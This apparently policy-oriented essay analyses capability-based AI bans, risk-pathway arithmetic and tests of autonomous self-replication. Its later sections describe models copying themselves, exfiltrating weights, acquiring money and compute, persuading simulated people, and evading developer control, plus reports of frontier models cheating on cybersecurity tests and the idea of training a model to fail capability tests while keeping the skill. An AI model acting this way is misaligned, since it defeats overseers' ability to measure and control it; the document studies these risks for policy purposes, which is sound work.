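# Capabilities as proxies for harm in capability-triggered AI prohibitions

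## What capability-triggered prohibitions forbid and why they use capabilities

A capability-triggered prohibition forbids people to build, keep or release an AI system because of something the system can do, before it has harmed anyone. "Capability" here means what a system can do when given suitable prompting, tools and effort, such as copying itself onto other computers or coaching a chemist through the synthesis of a nerve agent. The people who propose these rules fear a catastrophe that they expect the capability to cause, and seldom object to the capability itself. They use the capability as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the catastrophe. The value of such a rule therefore depends largely on how closely the capability is correlated with the catastrophe.

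### What the proposals forbid

Scientists from China and the West drew up an early list of five "red lines" for AI in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks on extreme risks from AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Turing Award-winning pioneers of neural networks, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* contains the list, which the signatories offered as a means of international coordination and did not regard as complete. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying. No system should "take actions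 to unduly increase its power and influence". No system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The other two lines rule out systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, and systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would or could cross the other lines.

The five lines on this list restrict different kinds of thing, which anyone turning it into law would have to take into account. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system is able to do. The line on power seeking restricts what a system actually does, and the weapons line restricts what people can do with its help. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI described the statement as a call to prohibit the development of systems that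 can replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators. That is stricter than what the scientists signed, because a system that could seek power but never does would break FAR.AI's version but not the original.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The campaign leaves the wording of the limits to governments, so its "red lines" can mean limits on abilities or on conduct.

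The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much more specific. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. Their first one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also counts any system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

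The bill's wording differs from the earlier summary's. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system meets the bill's first limb if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and that the second limb now covers the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment. The summary's first limb required only matching human performance, so a system that equalled competent professionals in many fields would have fallen under the summary but may escape the bill.

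The two limbs also differ greatly in how close they are to the harm. A system that can plan and execute the destruction of humanity lacks only the decision to do it, or a user who wants it done. The ability to beat people at most tasks is broader and covers a good deal of benign work, and the sponsors merely expect it to lead to disaster. But testers could at least compare a system's performance with that of humans, whereas nobody can run a full trial of the destruction of humanity. Moving the trigger closer to the catastrophe tends to make it harder to test.

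According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the Sanders-Casar bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for, and monitoring would burden developers far less than a ban. The bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban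 artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a draft bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. In support, the institute cites the dangers of cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and the evasion of human control. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). In a brief for American policymakers, ControlAI, the campaign group that wrote Sobel's bill, proposes a regulator that would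 license frontier developers and prohibit capabilities such as unauthorised replication, "environmental breakout" and autonomous self-improvement.

### Four kinds of limit

These proposals mix different kinds of limits, and people often use the same words for them. The table follows the working definitions given to 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The table's examples are illustrative, except for the compute figure.

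| Kind of limit | What the rule-maker states | What follows when a system crosses it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The amount of computation used in training | Usually closer scrutiny; in the Sanders–Casar bill, a pause | 10^25 operations |
| Capability threshold | A capability, together with the safeguards adequate for it | The developer may proceed if the safeguards are in place | A model that can help a novice make a pathogen needs screened users and secure storage |
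| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | The developer may not proceed | Nobody may build a model that can help a novice make a pathogen |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | The developer must lower the risk or stop | No more than a stated yearly chance of 1,000 deaths |

Schuett and colleagues warn that the terminology is not settled. Some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a capability paired with safeguards, as the table does, but the term could also mean the capability alone, with safeguards as the response to crossing it. "Red line" has no universally accepted definition either.

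The most important difference here between a capability threshold and a red line is whether a developer can proceed by showing that its safeguards work. Suppose a model can help a novice make a pathogen. Under a capability threshold, its developer may go ahead after showing that the model refuses such requests, that only vetted laboratories have access, and that thieves are unlikely to get a copy. Under a red line, the model is prohibited despite this evidence. A poor proxy is therefore a much more serious mistake in a red line. If the capability turns out to have little to do with catastrophe, a capability threshold will have made the developer take some unnecessary precautions, whereas a red line will have deprived everyone of the system.

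The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. The Act addresses "systemic risk", roughly large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society across the EU. It ties that risk to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Both proxies can fail, since a developer can waste a large amount of computation on a mediocre model, and a very capable model can have good safeguards. The Act allows for some of these errors. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below it. Providers of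 classified models must evaluate them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, so a provider whose model is wrongly classified has to do some extra compliance work. Sanders and Casar chose the same threshold to trigger a pause instead.

### Why forbid the capability and not the harm

Most law applies only after someone has caused or attempted harm. A drafter could likewise make it a grave crime to cause a catastrophe with AI and leave developers to work out how to avoid one, which would spare every harmless system. The first objection is that some catastrophes are irreversible. Sanders told reporters that he feared an event on the scale of the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, and no court can undo either. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who announced the Global Call, made the same argument in remarks in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*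 (2025). He said the goal is to prevent large-scale and potentially irreversible risks, and that reacting after a major incident comes too late.

The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability deters too little when the injurer cannot pay for the harm or is likely to escape suit, and that a regulator may then do better by controlling the dangerous activity beforehand. Both conditions fit an AI catastrophe well. A company can lose no more than it owns, however many people die, and in the worst cases that Sanders and Casar have in mind, no functioning court would remain. Punishment might still deter developers who feared it enough, but the threat of prison does little to restrain engineers who sincerely believe that their system is safe.

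Capabilities are also a practical trigger because regulators can test for them in advance. Regulators have no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, so if they had to prove that a given model would cause one, they would nearly always fail. They could, however, give the model a task and see whether it succeeds.

This last argument is weaker for a ban on building than for a ban on release, because testers can find a forbidden capability only after the developer has built a system that has it. Sanders and Casar partly acknowledge this problem, since their summary includes powers to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which is a good reason for a bill aimed at capabilities to include a compute threshold as well.

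Some people who worry about superintelligence still doubt that a ban is the right response. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but, as Roll Call reports, did not endorse a ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The disagreement is largely about how much a rule should be allowed to cover, an old question in legal theory.

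### Rules as generalisations

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of rules as proxies in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule rests on a generalisation that serves some background purpose. One of his examples is a restaurant that bars dogs because they tend to annoy the customers. The purpose is to prevent annoyance, and "dog" is the proxy. The rule keeps out a quiet dog that would have bothered nobody, and it lets in a shouting customer. In Schauer's view, the staff are following a rule only if they turn the quiet dog away too. If they look behind the rule to its purpose each time, they are using a rule of thumb. This rigidity produces some bad results, but Schauer thought it could be worth having because it makes decisions predictable and keeps them out of the hands of people who might judge badly. A drafter might, for example, not trust a developer under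 commercial pressure to decide whether its own model is the harmless exception.

A speed limit has the same two faults, over-inclusion and under-inclusion. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that would not have caused the harm it aims to prevent, and under-inclusive when it fails to cover cases that do cause it. Suppose that 1,000 cars use a street in a day, that 200 of them exceed the limit, and that without enforcement 5 of the 1,000 would hit someone, 4 of them while speeding. The limit is over-inclusive for 196 of the 200 speeders (98%) and under-inclusive for 1 of the 5 dangerous drivers (20%). If C is the capability (or the speeding) and H is the harm, the over-inclusion rate is the probability of no H given C, and the under-inclusion rate is the probability of no C given H. These rates are shares of different groups, so neither can be calculated from the other alone. When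 the harm is rare, over-inclusion can be very high even if the rule catches nearly every dangerous case.

Drafters could avoid a fixed proxy by writing a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed or on releasing an AI system that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret and apply, so a rule is most worthwhile where the same conduct comes up often. Kaplow also argues that rules are not inherently cruder than standards, since lawmakers can write a complex rule with exceptions and several conditions. People who think otherwise are usually comparing a simple rule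 with a complex standard.

Kaplow's reasoning gives grounds for both a standard and a rule when applied to frontier AI. Only a few companies train the most powerful systems, so the conduct is infrequent, which weakens the case for investing in a detailed rule. But a standard that waits for a judge is of little use if the judgment comes after the catastrophe. Licensing is a middle option because an official can apply a broad standard to each system before its release. The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill could work this way. However, developers would know less about what the law forbids when they start to build than under a detailed rule, and much would depend on the official's judgment.

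Traffic engineers can count crashes, compare streets and adjust a speed limit, but regulators have no comparable data for AI prohibitions. A banned system never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have been harmless, and the first clear evidence that a prohibition covers too little could be the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A drafter therefore has to justify the proxy by explaining how the capability would lead to the harm.

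## Tracing the path from a capability to the harm

Explaining how a capability would lead to a catastrophe requires first deciding how bad an event must be to count as one. Legislators in California and New York have set numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 operations, will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such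 as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislators passed it in 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* defines this as an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or destroyed $1 billion or more of property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article, including its ban on deployment, and adopted California's definition almost word for word. California's own threshold was once higher, at more than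 100 people, according to an earlier committee analysis by the California State Assembly. Both laws now require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. Neither forbids a capability, but the drafter of a prohibition could borrow their definition.

Many people would call this a low bar for a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gave more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. These figures are 20,000 times the casualty threshold and 100 times the damage threshold in the two statutes. The choice of threshold affects how good a proxy a capability is. A single criminal with a capable model might plausibly injure 60 people, but killing a million would take far more material, time and luck, so the same capability could be a fairly good proxy for the statutory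 harm and a very poor one for the larger harm.

The next step is to list everything that must happen between the capability and the harm. For example, a model might be able to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants. Unless the model acts on its own, somebody has to want to disrupt a city's water supply. That person needs access to a version of the model that will help, which may mean getting past its refusals, keeping an account open or stealing a copy. That person must also do the work the model does not, such as learning how a particular plant operates and staying unnoticed inside its network. Finally, the defences have to fail, including the alarms, the manual controls and the staff who could shut off the supply before anyone drinks from it.

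SB 53 leaves this middle part of the path to developers, who must set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Few developers seem to have mapped it thoroughly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

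### Multiplying the steps

Once the steps are on paper, a simple formula combines them:

Expected events per year = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

N is the number of attempts a year, and each p is the probability that an attempt gets through one step, given that it got through the earlier ones. The following table uses illustrative numbers for a four-step attack that 10 groups try each year.

| Case | Attempts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Expected events a year |
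|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| AI helps with step 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| AI helps with step 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Without AI, attackers get through step 1 half the time and step 2 a tenth of the time, and the attack succeeds about once a century. AI help with either step raises that step's success rate by 40 percentage points, so the two kinds of help would look equally impressive in a test. But help with step 1 multiplies the expected number of successful attacks by 1.8, and help with step 2 multiplies it by 5, because the effect depends only on the ratio of the new success rate to the old one. Even perfect help with step 1 could only double the expected number, whereas perfect help with step 2 could increase it tenfold. A drafter should therefore look for the steps that stop most attackers now, which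 may not be the ones where AI performs best.

The calculation can also be run backwards, to find the capability that would make the risk unacceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a model of the pathway to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. They consider risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on directly, and capabilities easier to evaluate. Suppose the limit in the example is 0.02 events a year, or one every 50 years. Help with step 2 exceeds the limit once it raises the chance of success at that step above 0.2, but help with step 1 never does, because even certain success at step 1 gives exactly 0.02 events a year. On these numbers, a prohibition on the first capability would only stop something whose risk is acceptable by itself.

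The formula makes the answer look more certain than it is, partly because the example keeps attempts fixed at 10 a year. AI could increase that number by making attempts cheaper and leading more people to believe they would succeed. If the help with step 2 also tripled the number of attempts, the expected number of events would be 0.15 a year, three times the figure in the table.

The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose that one attacker in ten is competent and always gets through steps 2 and 3, while the others always fail at both. An analyst who looked at each step separately would find a success rate of 0.1 for each and multiply them to get 0.01. But the true probability of passing both is 0.1, because everyone who passes step 2 also passes step 3. The expected number of events without AI is therefore 0.1 a year, ten times the figure in the table. The formula is still correct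 if the analyst uses the probability of passing step 3 among attackers who have passed step 2, which is 1. Such probabilities are hard to find because few attackers get far enough to be observed.

An attacker may also have several ways to complete a step. If a deceptive email would get an attacker into a network with probability 0.3, and a software flaw would independently do so with probability 0.2, an attacker who tries both gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. A rule that removed the software route would lower this only to 0.3.

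### Comparing with a world without the model

A model that gives someone dangerous information adds no danger if they would have got the same information from a library. This point is central to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download. They argued that analysts should estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with what people could already do without it. Under their framework, the analyst specifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainty. They applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not shown how much risk open models added.

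Estimates of marginal risk go out of date quickly. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues saw little evidence that open models had made it much easier for attackers to find software flaws. Two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reported that a single automated system had found 203 confirmed "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in open-source code.

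The result also depends on the analyst's baseline. SB 53 and RAISE exclude the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. Companies do not always use such a strict baseline. Anterola and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account when it assesses marginal risk. If ten successive models each increase the risk by 20% over the one before, every release looks like a modest change, but the total risk grows about sixfold (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2).

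Comparing a model with its rivals has some merit. If an equally capable model is already free to download, forbidding one company to release another will prevent very little harm. That is a good reason not to single out the company, but a poor reason to reject a prohibition that covers every developer, since such a rule could have stopped the rival model too. For a general prohibition, the sensible baseline for measuring a model's harm is a world without any of the models the rule would forbid.

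### Whether safety is a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. Their example is phishing, in which fraudsters use emails to trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software. When asked to write a persuasive email to a company's staff, a model lacks the context to distinguish a request from the company's marketing department from one by a criminal. The harmful part may be a link or an attachment that the sender adds later. Training the model to refuse would therefore block honest users or miss criminals, and often do both. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email filters.

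A model affects some of the probabilities in the formula, while other people and institutions determine the rest. Anterola and colleagues roughly calculate how much this could matter for cyberattacks, starting from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide. They estimate how many more attacks would occur and succeed with a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026, and scale the result by the model's exposure to attackers. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow, which implies about $67 billion a year of added harm with public access. They chose most of the inputs themselves and compare a yearly total with a statutory figure for a single incident, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. The calculation still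 shows how tight controls could make an otherwise unacceptable model acceptable.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a capability is not sufficient for harm, but regulating it can still make sense. Dynamite is also harmless until someone misuses it, and governments license it because they can control explosives more easily than intentions. The case for a prohibition depends on whether anyone can keep the probabilities of the other steps toward harm low. Filters stop many phishing emails, and most requests for persuasive writing are honest. When a developer makes weights downloadable, however, it permanently loses control over who has access, and users can remove the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues accordingly allow for open weights to create more exposure than public access through the developer's own service.

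A sufficiently capable model can also meet conditions for harm that used to depend on something else, such as the attacker's skill. A model that only drafts emails leaves most of the work to the attacker, while one that carries out a whole intrusion replaces human skill at many steps. Testers have measured this on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. No model completed all 32 steps before 2026. That year, according to figures that Anterola and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. These results don't give the success rate of real crimes, and ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around 2 in 10 runs from roughly 3% to 56%. Still, as one system covers more of the path, the harm depends on fewer outside conditions, so the system's capability should track the harm more closely.

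The argument is therefore strongest against a red line on a capability, such as persuasive writing, that helps with one common step and has many legitimate uses. It is much weaker against a rule on systems that can complete an attack by themselves. Between these cases, it supports a capability threshold, under which controlling access and strengthening defences count in the developer's favour.

### When a marker improves and the outcome gets worse

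Medicine has a long history of proxies that seemed reliable but weren't. Doctors in the 1980s knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The beats were a surrogate endpoint, a marker that researchers measure in place of the outcome patients care about.

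The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could themselves provoke fatal heart rhythms. Irregular beats did correlate with death, but doctors could not infer from that correlation what would happen when they suppressed the beats.

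A capability rule could fail in a similar way, because it gives developers a reason to change the marker. A developer could train a model to fail the test for a forbidden skill without removing the underlying knowledge. The danger would remain, because a user could recover that knowledge with a little further training. A rule could also add a new danger, as the drugs did. If it kept defenders from using AI to find and repair software flaws, criminals who found those flaws by other means could exploit them more easily.

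The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a demanding criterion for surrogate endpoints in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once researchers know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome. For a capability to meet an equivalent criterion, no other fact about the model could change regulators' estimate of the harm once they knew whether it had the capability. Capabilities fail this test because the harm depends heavily on whether the model is available to everyone or to ten vetted laboratories. A rule that combines the capability with the conditions of release would come closer to meeting the criterion.

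Some medical markers have proved much more reliable. Regulators accept the amount of HIV in the blood as evidence that a treatment works, because trials of many drugs linked lower levels to fewer cases of AIDS and fewer deaths. Nobody can run such trials on AI catastrophes, but researchers can test single steps of a pathway, as they have for biological weapons, and estimate the rest.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

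The most detailed public attempt to make such estimates for cybercrime comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit, and its collaborators. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models that link AI benchmark scores to yearly damage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks per attacker per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage per successful attack.

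One model covers professional criminals who break into small and medium-sized businesses, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, it assumes 10 groups that each attempt 200 attacks a year. An attack has nine steps, and the best guesses for the chance of success at each are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining an administrator's privileges, 65% for spreading to other machines, and between 80% and 90% for the other five. The chance of completing all nine is only 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, mostly in recovery costs. Multiplying the number of groups, the attacks per group, the chance of success, and the cost of a successful attack gives about $102 million a year.

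To add AI, the researchers used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine human experts gave estimates for the small-business model. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts and ran 100,000 simulations with its answers. The table gives the most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

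| AI that attackers can use | Criminal groups | Attacks per group a year | Total damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models in October 2025 | 12 (4–58) | 215 (71–588) | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) |
| A model that solves both benchmarks reliably | 18 (5–64) | 250 (72–712) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The step up to a model that solves both benchmarks roughly doubles the most likely damage. But the range for the October 2025 models alone spans a factor of about 200, so the uncertainty is far larger than the effect of the higher scores. The similar totals do not show that AI made no difference by October 2025, because the $102 million baseline came from simple multiplication and the later figures came from simulations. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups gave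 similar probabilities and disagreed mainly about quantities, such as the number of attacks.

Some of the links between the benchmarks and the crime are also weak. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to predict the size of ransoms, while acknowledging that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. They assumed that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the October 2025 models appeared to lower the expected damage. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the overly narrow ranges those experts gave. They advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

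The benchmarks also become outdated. The leading model solved 55% of Cybench when the researchers ran their simulations. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. A drafter who had written a Cybench score into law would have needed a new measure within a year.

Even a perfect forecast from the ransomware model would not show whether an AI system poses a catastrophic risk as SB 53 and RAISE define it. At $815,000 each, more than 1,200 successful attacks would be needed to cause $1 billion in damage, and attacks on separate businesses would not normally count as a single incident. An AI system could therefore add billions of dollars a year to the cost of ransomware without meeting the definition. A drafter who wants to cover cumulative damage needs to set a limit on the yearly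 total as well as on the single incident.

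## Measuring whether a model has the capability: the case of autonomous replication

Every estimate of a path to harm starts from a claim about what a model can do, and testers can get that claim wrong. Autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes running copies of itself without human help, is one of the most tested items on the IDAIS list of red lines. The results have been confusing because researchers have reported the capability in models weaker than ones other testers had found to lack it.

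### What it means to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a "conditional analysis". Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model is "trying" to do a task if its output is best explained as an attempt at that task rather than another, which does not imply that the model wants anything. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester writes "plus" instead of the symbol. A model told to answer "57" to everything would get the original sum right but fail the first check.

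In the full definition, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Those conditions include the wording of the prompt, the software that turns the model's calculations into text, and any tools the model can use. Testers call the work of finding good conditions elicitation, and it can greatly change results. For example, a model that fails when asked for just the answer may succeed when asked to reason step by step.

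Because of the words "some set", reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model has the capability, while a failure rules out only the conditions that the testers tried. Harding and Sharadin give the example of an expert on Ming vases who misjudges one in a badly lit room but is still an expert. To show that a model lacks a capability, testers would have to argue that no prompt, tool or amount of effort would bring it out.

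A success can also mislead if the model got the right result in the wrong way. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its high score was weak evidence of causal reasoning. Cheating also makes a success weaker evidence of capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in five frontier models doing cybersecurity tasks, it found it in all five.

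These are problems of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its name suggests. Part of this is ecological validity, or how closely the test resembles the conditions in which the ability would matter. The name "self-replication" suggests a difficult task. A test of it might require a system to escape from a guarded data centre and survive on the open internet for months, or only to copy a folder and start a program.

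### The red line that weak models crossed

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that two freely downloadable models could replicate autonomously. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, connected each model to software that let it plan and type commands on a computer, then told it to replicate itself on that machine. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate running copy that worked like the original and did not depend on it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in 5 of 10, and neither model refused the instruction in any trial.

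OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own, stronger models. The Fudan team's project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, quotes Google DeepMind's finding that its Gemini 1.0 models could not complete any task in its evaluation. Pan and colleagues said they mostly followed the companies' approach but made the model plan three steps ahead and review its progress in more detail. That might account for some of the difference. The companies had also set different tasks and published few details of their software, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from better elicitation and how much from an easier test.

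Some of the trials failed for basic reasons. In three trials, Llama did not work out what replication required, such as giving the copy a running model of its own. In another, a system shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault.

A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion parameters. Only models above a certain score on a general benchmark could replicate, which suggests that the capability came with general competence and that a developer would struggle to leave it out.

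The definition in the follow-up covers copying to a device that the system "has access to", which leaves out most of what would make replication dangerous. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, calls the task rather trivial, since it consisted mainly of running commands, copying files and fixing errors. It also points out that the systems would not have met the standard for "autonomous replication and adaptation" set by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That standard requires a system to earn money, use it to obtain more computing power, and improve itself.

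### Scoring the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into four parts. A system has to obtain its own weights from where its developer stores them, obtain money or computing power, get a copy running on new machines, and keep it running there without humans regaining control. The institute built 20 families of tasks covering these parts and tested seven frontier models on them in closed environments, simulating outside services where possible.

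The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute used only the hardest version of each task. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They could not pass the identity checks that financial companies require, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic security or to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that no model could yet do every part of autonomous replication.

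The scores can make a model look more reliable than it is, because they measure "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time scores 50% (1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5). Pass@10 is a sensible measure for tasks that a system can retry unnoticed, such as writing a program, but a poor one for tasks where the first failure raises an alarm, such as stealing weights from a guarded server.

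The institute designed RepliBench to provide evidence that a model cannot replicate autonomously. If a model fails the component tasks, it probably cannot complete the whole process, and a developer can use that result in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The institute does not claim that a model which passes every task could replicate in the real world. Moderate success rates on each task can still multiply to a low chance of completing the whole process.

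Both studies are now out of date. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found that several component skills were improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments. Success on its simplified replication tasks had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Much less information is public about particular models. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page, which tracks scores, went 13 months without an update after listing Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68%.

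### Results from 2026

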